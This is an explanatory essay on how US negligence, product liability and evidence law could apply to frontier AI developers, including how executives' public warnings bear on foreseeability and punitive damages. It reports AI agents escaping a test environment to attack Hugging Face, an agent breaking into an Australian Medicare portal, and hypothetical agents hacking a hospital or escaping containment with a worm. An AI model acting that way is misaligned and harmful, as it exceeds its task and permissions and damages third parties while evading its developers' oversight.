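# Negligence and product liability as constraints on frontier AI developers, and the dispute over trial lawyers

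## How does a court decide that a company was negligent or sold a defective product?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and collect money for it. It covers car crashes and botched operations, as well as harm caused by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of those companies say publicly that the technology is dangerous, and many of the companies acknowledge that people could seriously misuse their systems, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Whether people injured by such a company can make it pay, and whether the prospect of paying would make it more careful, depend on what an injured person has to prove. Most of those rules are much older than AI.

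### The elements of negligence

In the United States, an injured person bears the cost of the injury unless the law makes someone else pay. The injured person can seek compensation through a tort claim, most commonly for negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person who sues) must prove that the defendant (the person or company sued) owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage.

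Suppose a delivery driver reads a text message at the wheel, hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg.

A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure particular people or classes of people. Motorists, for example, owe one to pedestrians and other drivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress. A judge decides whether a duty exists, and usually finds one when someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. California courts make exceptions only when public policy clearly supports them, according to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's official negligence instruction for jurors.

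Breach is conduct that falls short of reasonable care, and the jury normally decides whether it occurred. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians, and a driver reading a text fails to do so. Taking a risk is not by itself a breach. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not negligent unless the driver does something like speeding down a winding residential road.

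Causation has two parts. The first is whether the carelessness made any difference. Under Massachusetts's model jury instruction *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without it. If the pedestrian ran out so late that an attentive driver would also have hit her, her claim fails, however careless the driver was. The carelessness doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. The second part is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. A broken leg plainly qualifies, and nobody needs to have predicted exactly how the accident would happen.

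The last element is damage of a kind that the law recognises. The pedestrian can easily show this because she has a broken leg and medical bills, but plaintiffs who have lost only money often struggle to. In a 2019 case about a gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the gas company had a duty to guard against injuring people and property, but not against causing purely economic losses.

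The pedestrian would probably sue the delivery company as well as the driver. An employer is liable for the negligence of employees doing its work, and an AI company would likewise be liable for the negligence of its engineers. The pedestrian only has to prove that her case is more likely than not true, a far lower standard than in a criminal trial. If she was careless too, Massachusetts law reduces her award in proportion to her share of the fault, and she gets nothing if that share exceeds 50%.

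Courts consider foreseeability at more than one stage. A judge deciding on duty asks in general terms whether this category of conduct is likely enough to cause this kind of harm. The jury considers foreseeability more narrowly, for the particular defendant, both when deciding whether the conduct was careless and when deciding whether the carelessness was a legal cause of the injury. This is one reason lawyers are interested in what AI executives say publicly about the dangers of their products.

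### When is it careless to skip a precaution?

Breach is obvious in the driver's case, but much less so when a company has taken many precautions and the plaintiff says it should have taken one more. The best-known attempt at a general test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge.

In January 1944, a tug's crew and a harbourmaster rearranged the mooring lines of a group of barges off Manhattan. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in its hull. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke loose. If he had been on board, he would have found the leak and called for help, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner wanted compensation for the sinking, and the court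 had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

Judge Learned Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases and proposed that the answer depends on three variables: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the loss if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if

B < P × L

The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the attendant had some excuse, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not assign numbers to the three variables.

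Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so when the formula is used with numbers, P has to be the *extra* probability of harm from leaving out the precaution, as Jaeger (2025) explains in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*.

In an example with invented figures, a frontier developer is deciding whether to run a $2 million safety test before releasing a model. The test would cut the chance of the model causing $500 million of harm from 2% to 1%.

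| | Chance of harm | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the test | 2% | $10 million |
| With the test | 1% | $5 million |
| Difference | 1 percentage point | $5 million |

The test reduces the expected loss by $5 million and costs $2 million, so skipping it is careless. It would break even if it cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the developer could show that the test would have cut the risk only from 2% to 1.8%, the saving would be $1 million and skipping the test would be reasonable.

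The answer also depends on what B includes. On the usual economic reading, the burden includes the benefits the defendant gives up as well as the money it spends. If the test delayed the release and cost the developer another $4 million in lost revenue, B would be $6 million and the result would be reversed. Legal scholars disagree about whether B should count only the defendant's own costs or the costs to society as a whole. The choice could matter a great deal for a technology with large benefits to third parties.

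Jaeger gives *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* (1988) as an example of a case in which the arithmetic favoured the defendant. A company lost money to forged cheques and argued that its bank should have examined the signature on every cheque instead of checking a small random sample. The bank won. Examining every signature would have cost it about $125,000 more a year and stopped few if any additional forgeries.

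In the developer example, a plaintiff could prove breach and still lose, because she must also show that the test would more likely than not have prevented her injury, which means a probability above 50%. The test halves the risk, so half of the harms that occur without it would have occurred with it. On those figures alone, the chance that the test would have prevented her injury is exactly 50%. She would need something more specific, such as evidence that the test looked for the very fault that injured her.

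### What juries hear instead

Judges do not normally give jurors Hand's formula. They ask what a "reasonably careful person" (or company) would have done, and in many states say little more than that. Michigan's instruction, ICLE's *M Civ JI 10.02 Negligence of Adult*, tells jurors that the law does not say what such a person would do, and "That is for you to decide." Massachusetts jurors get more guidance and may consider how likely an injury was, how serious it could have been, how obvious the risk should have been to the defendant, and how much it would have cost to avoid. These factors include Hand's three variables, but judges do not ask jurors to multiply them.

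Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, described a large gap between these instructions and the opinions of appeal courts, which typically interpret negligence in terms of costs and benefits. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "Restatements" summarise the law for judges, sided with the appeal courts in 2010, listing the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors. But even judges may rely on the formula less than this suggests. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, counted only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during five decades on the bench, and found that he never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent.

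Jaeger tested whether jurors reach the formula's answers by intuition, giving 1,046 people short written cases that stated the burden, the probability and the loss in plain language. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost. But their judgments also became harsher as the risk grew, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and the probability of harm had the most influence. This effect of risk persisted even when Jaeger told participants whether a cost-benefit analysis justified the precaution.

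The harms that worry people most about frontier AI models are improbable but enormous. Jurors who respond mainly to probability would be easier on a developer that ran a tiny risk of catastrophe than on one that ran a larger risk of a smaller harm, even if the expected losses were equal. That is an extrapolation from simple vignettes, and real jurors hear days of testimony and argue with each other before they decide.

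The open-ended standard also makes verdicts hard to predict. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, note that in most cases a jury could reasonably decide either way, and that a different jury could reach the opposite conclusion about virtually identical conduct. So a developer that loses a case learns that one jury thought its testing inadequate, but may not learn what testing would have been enough.

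### Strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Under strict liability, defendants have to pay even if they took all the care they could. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and courts are reluctant to expand this category. For most companies, the more important form is product liability, which makes sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products.

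The modern rule dates from 1965, when the American Law Institute proposed that a commercial seller of a dangerously defective product should be liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted the rule, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook. One argument for it is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court gave another in a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler. He observed that an injured person can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process, and so can't identify what went wrong in it.

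The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. The Institute's 1998 Restatement recognises three kinds of defect, and liability is fully strict only for the first, manufacturing defects.

A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, as a single bad unit from a good production line does. The seller's care is irrelevant, but the plaintiff has to identify the departure, which can be hard. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), the rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup truck came apart, and the two sides disputed whether this caused the crash or resulted from it. The jury awarded the driver $215,380. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications.

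A *design defect* affects every unit. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. This is very close to negligence, because the jury again weighs a foreseeable risk against the burden of reducing it, with the alternative design in place of Hand's precaution. The main difference is that the jury judges the finished product rather than the company's care in making it. Some states use a test more favorable to plaintiffs, which is whether the product was as safe as consumers legitimately expect.

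A product has a *warning defect* when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence left it not reasonably safe. This test also depends mainly on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so a claim for failure to warn closely resembles a claim that the seller was negligent in not warning.

Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability as a mix of strict and negligence-like standards that varies by state. An AI model that worked as designed but hurt someone would presumably raise questions about design and warnings. If the court accepted that software is a product, a plaintiff who brought a "strict" liability claim would often still end up arguing about reasonableness.

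### Damages, discovery and settlement

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the plaintiff's losses. They cover costs such as medical bills and repairs, and can also cover pain and suffering. Courts may add punitive damages to punish and deter malicious or reckless conduct. Punitive damages are rare, and the Constitution and statutes can limit their size.

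Before any trial, the two sides go through discovery, in which each must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In a case against an AI developer, the documents could include internal test results and messages in which employees discussed a known risk. Discovery is expensive for both sides and can also embarrass the defendant.

Most viable claims settle before judgment, meaning the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the case. The rules of liability still matter, because both sides bargain based on what a court would probably do. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that if a plaintiff needs costly evidence to prove breach (that the developer was careless), she can expect a smaller settlement and may decide not to sue at all.

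Few injured people can afford to pay a lawyer by the hour for years of litigation, so their lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of the recovery that the client owes only if she wins or settles. A common rate is one third, so a lawyer would receive $100,000 from a $300,000 settlement and nothing if the client lost. This arrangement lets people without money sue, but it also gives lawyers a reason to turn down good claims that are worth too little to cover the cost of bringing them.

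### Why no new statute is necessary

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, one case at a time. A legislature can change it, and Congress can displace it. Ramakrishnan describes it as perhaps the oldest of the legal regimes relevant to AI, and says it applies to a new technology automatically, before anyone has passed a law about it. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence is, for now, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

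Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example of how negligence law could apply. A company's researchers, while assessing a new model, prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a weakness in the company's containment measures, escapes from the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. The owners of the machines could sue without an AI statute. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that a reasonably careful developer would have contained the worm better, and that better containment would have prevented the damage. They would sue under the law of their own states, and courts in different states could reach different conclusions.

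## Can a developer's public warnings be used against it?

Yes. An injured person can read a developer's warnings to a jury, and the rules of evidence make this fairly easy. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, imagine a plaintiff's lawyer doing this with the warnings of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and then pointing out that both companies sold the product anyway. Spelled out, the lawyer's argument runs as follows:

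1. The developer's leaders say the technology could cause grave harm, so the harm is foreseeable.
2. They know about the danger, so their care has to match it.
3. They release the model anyway, so a jury may find that they were careless, or that they consciously disregarded other people's safety.

A developer's public warnings are fairly strong evidence that a harm was foreseeable, at least when they describe the kind of harm that occurred. They are much weaker evidence of carelessness, because the plaintiff still has to identify something the developer should have done differently.

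### What developers have said

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks earlier Altman had told a US Senate committee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". In 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, he had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

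Amodei's warnings have become more urgent. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, according to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Semafor reported that he thought disaster plausible because AI is unpredictable, and that the dangers he named included AI seizing power and individuals creating bioweapons.

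Amodei gave his most detailed warning about a particular kind of accident in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task.

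Nobody was hurt in that incident, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and argued that every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

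Developers also publish more technical documents. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it and what the tests found. A *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will look for and the safeguards it will adopt if it finds them. An *incident report* describes what went wrong after a failure. These documents attract less attention than the essays, but most of them would be more useful to a plaintiff.

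### Which warnings prove that an injury was foreseeable?

Suppose an AI agent, while doing a routine job for a business customer, breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down a machine that a patient depends on. The patient survives with a lasting injury and sues the developer. The table ranks the documents she might use, from most to least helpful.

| Document | What it could help her prove | Main weakness |
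| --- | --- | --- |
| A test in which this model broke into outside systems | The developer knew about this very failure before release | The developer may have fixed the problem after the test |
| A report of an earlier break-in by one of the developer's agents | The failure also happens outside the laboratory | The model or the circumstances may have been different |
| A safety framework promising to contain agents | The developer itself thought containment necessary | The promise may go beyond reasonable care |
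| Amodei's warning about swarms | Anthropic's leader expected this general kind of harm | It does not concern a particular model |
| The 2023 extinction statement | The developer's leaders thought AI could be very dangerous | It has almost nothing to do with her injury |

The extinction statement ranks last because foreseeability depends on the kind of harm, and someone who fears that AI will exterminate humanity has not necessarily foreseen that a chatbot will deepen a teenager's depression. The statement may help a plaintiff a little with the judge's broad question about duty, but much less with the jury's narrower question.

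OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o is a good example of the more useful kind of evidence. OpenAI reported that some people who tried the model before its release had used language suggesting an emotional connection with it. In a suit by a user who became dependent on the chatbot, this modest observation would probably be more useful than all the extinction warnings combined.

A developer will find it harder to argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did if its own chief executive has called AI unpredictable. The injured person only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and an agent given a broad goal may choose steps that neither its user nor its developer had in mind. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that the independence of modern AI systems obscures the foreseeability and intent on which traditional legal doctrines depend.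 But Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies using autonomous systems that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that safeguards were inadequate.

The date of a warning also matters, because courts judge a company by what it knew, or should have known, when it acted. Amodei's September essay can't show what Anthropic knew when it released a model in 2025. It is much more relevant to a model that Anthropic releases, or keeps on the market, after September 2026.

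Silence would not necessarily have protected the developers, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have expected. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their products. A frontier developer would have trouble arguing that it had never considered a danger that its competitors discuss in public. A developer's own warning mainly spares the plaintiff from having to prove what the company should have known.

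Warnings also do not give anyone a negligence claim before an injury has occurred. Lawyers urged caution about preventive suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced one against five developers in November. Claims Journal reported that month that the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings but rely on California's laws against unfair business practices.

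### What the rules of evidence let in

The rule against hearsay generally bars courts from accepting an out-of-court statement as proof that what it asserts is true, partly because the other side can't cross-examine a document. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statements when a plaintiff offers them against that party. The exemption covers statements by people the company authorised to speak on a subject, and statements by employees about matters within the scope of their jobs. An essay by the chief executive should qualify easily, and so should a system card or a safety researcher's internal message complaining about a test.

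The exemption covers only statements offered against the party that made them, so Anthropic could not use it to offer Amodei's essay as proof that Anthropic was careful. But if a plaintiff reads the jury one alarming paragraph, Rule 106 lets the company introduce any other part that in fairness the jurors should consider at the same time. This could matter a good deal for the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless", a word that lawyers associate with punitive damages. He was contrasting that with Anthropic's approach, which he says has tried to put caution ahead of speed.

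Using one company's warning against another is harder. Amodei does not speak for OpenAI, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI could use his essay to show that OpenAI's leaders had heard about the danger, but could less easily use it to show that the danger was real. Rule 801(d)(2) may offer a way around this, because it also covers a statement that a party "adopted or believed to be true". Altman and Elon Musk both said they agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably answer that agreeing with a proposal does not mean endorsing every factual claim in the essay.

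Even when the hearsay rule does not bar evidence, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as proof. In a trial about one hospital patient's injury, a developer's warnings about human extinction would be an obvious candidate for exclusion. Jurors would learn little about the injury from them and might be frightened into punishing the company for a catastrophe that has not happened.

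Plaintiffs usually have less success using safety improvements that a company makes after an accident. Rule 407 bars them from proving negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning with evidence of a later measure that would have made the injury less likely. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons in its notes, which accompany Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010). The first is that a repair is not really an admission of fault, since a careful company might also make one after a pure accident. An English judge in 1869 mocked the idea that because the world grows wiser with age, it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the committee found more impressive, is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

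The patient could not prove that the developer had been careless by showing that, after her injury, it blocked its agents from connecting to hospital networks. She could use that evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the developer that such a block was not technically feasible. In 1961, the Ninth Circuit let plaintiffs in a plane crash case use Boeing's later redesign of an alternator shaft in this way.

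The rule covers only changes made after the injury in the case. If a second patient is hurt a month later because some customers are still running the old version of the agent, the rule would not stop her from using the block as evidence against the developer. Frontier developers change their models and safeguards often, so the same update could be excluded from one trial and be important evidence in the next.

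Incident reports get less protection from use as evidence than repairs do. Courts generally do not count a review or study after an accident as a remedial measure, according to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, a chapter on evidence law. Plaintiffs may therefore be able to use a developer's frank public account of what went wrong, even if the judge excludes the part about the fix. In a later case, an earlier accident can also be evidence that the company knew about the defect.

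State courts will hear many of these cases under their own rules of evidence. Most states have a rule similar to Rule 407, but the details vary. Hawaii lets plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove that a product was defective, according to LegalFix. The California Supreme Court decided in the 1970s that the state's version does not apply to strict product liability claims, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect admissible to prove the defect. A plaintiff could try to argue that some system cards are such notices.

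### Does a greater danger require greater care?

Courts have long said that more dangerous activities call for more precautions. In *Hysell v. Swift* (1899), a Missouri court wrote that anyone in an unusually dangerous occupation must use every readily attainable safety device known to science. Modern courts usually ask only for reasonable care in the circumstances, but those circumstances include how dangerous the activity is.

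Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it is expected to prevent, gives the same result. If a botnet would do $200 billion of damage, a precaution that lowers the chance of one by only a tenth of a percentage point is worth $200 million. An executive who describes an enormous potential loss therefore helps justify expensive safeguards.

But the size of the loss is only one part of the calculation. Amodei did not say how likely the botnet was, and a plaintiff would need evidence of how much a particular safeguard would have reduced the risk. Without that evidence, the warning shows that the developer was doing something dangerous, but not that it was careless. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars every year, but courts do not treat selling a car as negligent in itself.

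Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay from November, is more useful to plaintiffs because in it he wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. For instance, whether someone can misuse a system to carry out a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developer put in place and how it tested them. He added that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, though good choices can make them very small. A defence lawyer would quote the statement that the risks can't be reduced to zero, but the rest makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that a harmful act by one of its models was beyond its control.

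### Safety frameworks and the tugs without radios

A plaintiff who has to name a missing precaution can look first in the developer's own safety framework. Suppose the company promised to test every new agent for unauthorised break-ins, then released one without the test. The plaintiff could present the company's own standard to the jury without needing an expert to devise one.

Courts commonly let jurors consider a company's internal rules, but breaking them is not automatically negligence. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat the store's employee manual as evidence of what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. A company may choose to be more careful than the law requires, and the court did not want to turn that choice into a legal obligation.

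A frontier developer could make the same argument about an ambitious framework. The argument would be more convincing for an extra safeguard than for a measure the company had described as necessary to prevent a catastrophe. Vague wording would also help the developer, since a promise to take "appropriate" measures gives jurors little to judge its conduct against.

A developer that kept all its promises and had a framework as good as anyone else's would have a stronger defence, but it could still be found negligent, because an entire industry can be careless. The classic authority is Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

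In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges full of coal up the Atlantic coast. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast radio forecasts that would have led careful captains to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Four other tows had done so, at least partly because of the morning forecast. The captains of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* did not hear the forecasts, because the only radios on board were their own sets, which were not working.

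The tugs' owner argued that tug companies had not generally adopted radios. Hand accepted that reasonable practice is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. The court held the tugs liable because a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and would have warned the captains about the weather.

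Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, rely on the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. These standards include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US government agency that develops technical standards. If courts ask what is reasonable rather than what is usual, a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors ignore the same recommendation. That is right, but a court could also decide that a recommendation goes further than reasonable care requires.

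Kierans and colleagues also describe going without a radio as the common practice at the time. But Hand found no custom either way, since one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest left that to their crews. Because some operators had thought the device necessary, he was willing to say that they were right and "the others too slack".

This narrower reasoning may matter more for AI. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. He wanted governments to require the same of other developers. Even if no government does, a plaintiff suing one of Anthropic's competitors could compare Anthropic to the company with the radios, arguing that it had committed to a precaution the competitor had not.

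The plaintiff would have a harder time proving causation than the barge owners did. The captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like the evening forecast, so the link between the missing radio and the loss was unusually clear. It is much less obvious what an outside evaluator would have noticed before a particular accident, or whether the company would have listened.

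The men in charge of the barges had apparently made some dramatic and damaging admissions about how badly their vessels leaked. Hand also found a few of these too extravagant to believe, observing that "watermen are not given to understatement". A defence lawyer might argue that technology executives exaggerate too. But Amodei has published several long essays on the dangers of AI, and jurors might not think better of a company whose lawyer told them that its chief executive had been exaggerating.

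### When knowledge leads to punitive damages

A company can be negligent if it should have known about a danger, but a jury normally needs evidence that it did know before awarding punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen write that punitive damages "turn on whether you knew the danger and shipped anyway", which is roughly right but omits some demanding conditions.

To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. Malice includes despicable conduct that shows a conscious disregard for other people's safety. In a 1979 case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court said the defendant must have been aware of the *probable* dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. An executive who thinks there is a small chance of catastrophe, and spends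 heavily on reducing it, does not fit that description well.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) is a much better fit. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system of the Pinto, a small car, was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. Ford could have made it safer for a few dollars per car, but went ahead with production. A boy was severely burned when a Pinto caught fire after such a collision. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced award. The evidence against Ford was its test results on the defect that injured the boy and its decision not to use an inexpensive fix.

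An AI developer would be in a similar position if its tests showed an agent breaking into outside systems and its managers released the agent without an inexpensive safeguard because they were in a hurry.

A chief executive's public statements could also help a plaintiff seek punitive damages in California. The state allows such damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct, for example by authorising it or by knowing about it and approving it afterwards. Large companies often argue that the people who knew about a problem were too junior to count. That argument is less plausible if the chief executive has published an essay about the problem, but the plaintiff must still connect him, or another senior manager, to the decision that hurt her.

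The US Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages, holding in 2003 that they will seldom be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensatory damages. A developer's public warnings are therefore unlikely to lead to a billion-dollar verdict over a modest injury.

### Is it better to have hidden the danger?

Asbestos and tobacco companies also knew much about the dangers of their products but tried to keep it secret. In 1935 the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an asbestos company, wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, a competitor, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Plaintiffs' lawyers did not obtain this correspondence until the 1970s, by which time many thousands of workers had inhaled the fibres. In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 its chief executive told Congress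 under oath that he did not believe it was.

The secrecy protected these companies for decades. When the documents came out, jurors could see that the companies had known of the dangers and had kept workers and smokers from learning facts that might have led them to protect themselves. Concealment can support a separate fraud claim, and it makes punitive damages much more likely.

When a frontier developer publicly warns of a danger, plaintiffs don't have to spend years looking for the first proof that it knew. VandeHei and Allen conclude that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expect company lawyers to argue for less of it. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability will discourage developers from investigating risks in the first place.

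Calling public warnings "terrible" for a developer's defence seems too strong. The plaintiff could often have proved foreseeability without them, and a developer that has been open about a danger is harder to portray as malicious. Warnings hurt a developer most when it describes a specific danger and then does little about it. Acting on the danger would have helped its defence, whether or not it had issued a warning.

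A developer can also be open about AI in general but secretive about a particular model. *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997) concerned a man who started smoking in 1952 and later died of lung cancer. The Supreme Court of Texas ruled that the general health risks of cigarettes were already common knowledge when he started, so the company had no duty to warn him of them. But the company had not shown that the risk of addiction was also common knowledge, so claims based on addiction could go ahead. Similarly, a developer that has often said AI might destroy humanity has not told anyone that its latest agent failed a security test last month. If it kept that result to itself, its public warnings might make its position worse, because they would show that it understood why such results were important.

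The warnings can also support a developer's defence. VandeHei and Allen expect the companies' lawyers to argue that their clients often talked about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. The September essay describes years of safety research, and Lotz reported in November that Anthropic had also delayed training (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). A company that gives up time or money for safety may well impress jurors.

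They would probably also want evidence about the product in the case. OpenAI's answer in *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, relied partly on the testing it had done before releasing the model. This kind of defence is more relevant than any number of essays, but it invites the plaintiff to ask what the tests covered, what they found, and whether anyone wanted more time for them.

### Warnings to users do not bind strangers

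A developer might argue that people who have heard about a danger can decide for themselves whether to accept it. This argument has some force against the developer's own customers. If a business reads in the system card that an agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, then gives it unsupervised access to sensitive systems, the business may share the blame for any resulting harm. If it sues, a clear warning could reduce its award or defeat a claim that the developer failed to warn it. But a manufacturer that could easily have removed a hazard generally can't rely on a warning instead.

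The hospital patient is in a different position. She was not a customer, did not agree to the terms of service and had probably never heard of the agent. The law sometimes bars claims by people who knowingly and voluntarily accepted a risk, but she did not accept this one. Even if she had read Amodei's essays, she could not have used them to protect herself, because she had no say in which agents the developer released or how its customers used them.

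## Whom must a developer protect, and what would count as carelessness?

A frontier developer owes a duty of care to anyone it foreseeably puts at risk of physical injury or property damage, including people who have never used its products. The duty mostly does not cover people who lose only money or suffer only distress. Its requirements are much less clear, because courts have said very little about how carefully a developer must test, contain and monitor an AI agent. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 illustrate what a victim would have to prove.

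### The break-ins of June and July 2026

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. Emails and text messages showed delays and worries in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

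In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when its agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The models were looking for a solution to the test problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

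Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company's staff worked around the clock to respond, and it advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity and that Hugging Face had stopped it. But a Reuters report, listed in Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), cited sources who said OpenAI did not notice the activity for a week.

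Suppose that Hugging Face sues OpenAI for negligence in an American court. (The Australian government would probably have to rely on Australian law, which differs in its details.)

### The duty to strangers

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Hugging Face would therefore not need to show that it had a contract with OpenAI or had bought anything from it.

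OpenAI's internal use of the agents would make no difference to a negligence claim, because negligence covers risky conduct in general, while product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. Ramakrishnan gives an example with a much worse outcome, in which a developer uses an unreleased model to sell its other products on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks him. The brother could sue for negligence even though the developer had never sold the model.

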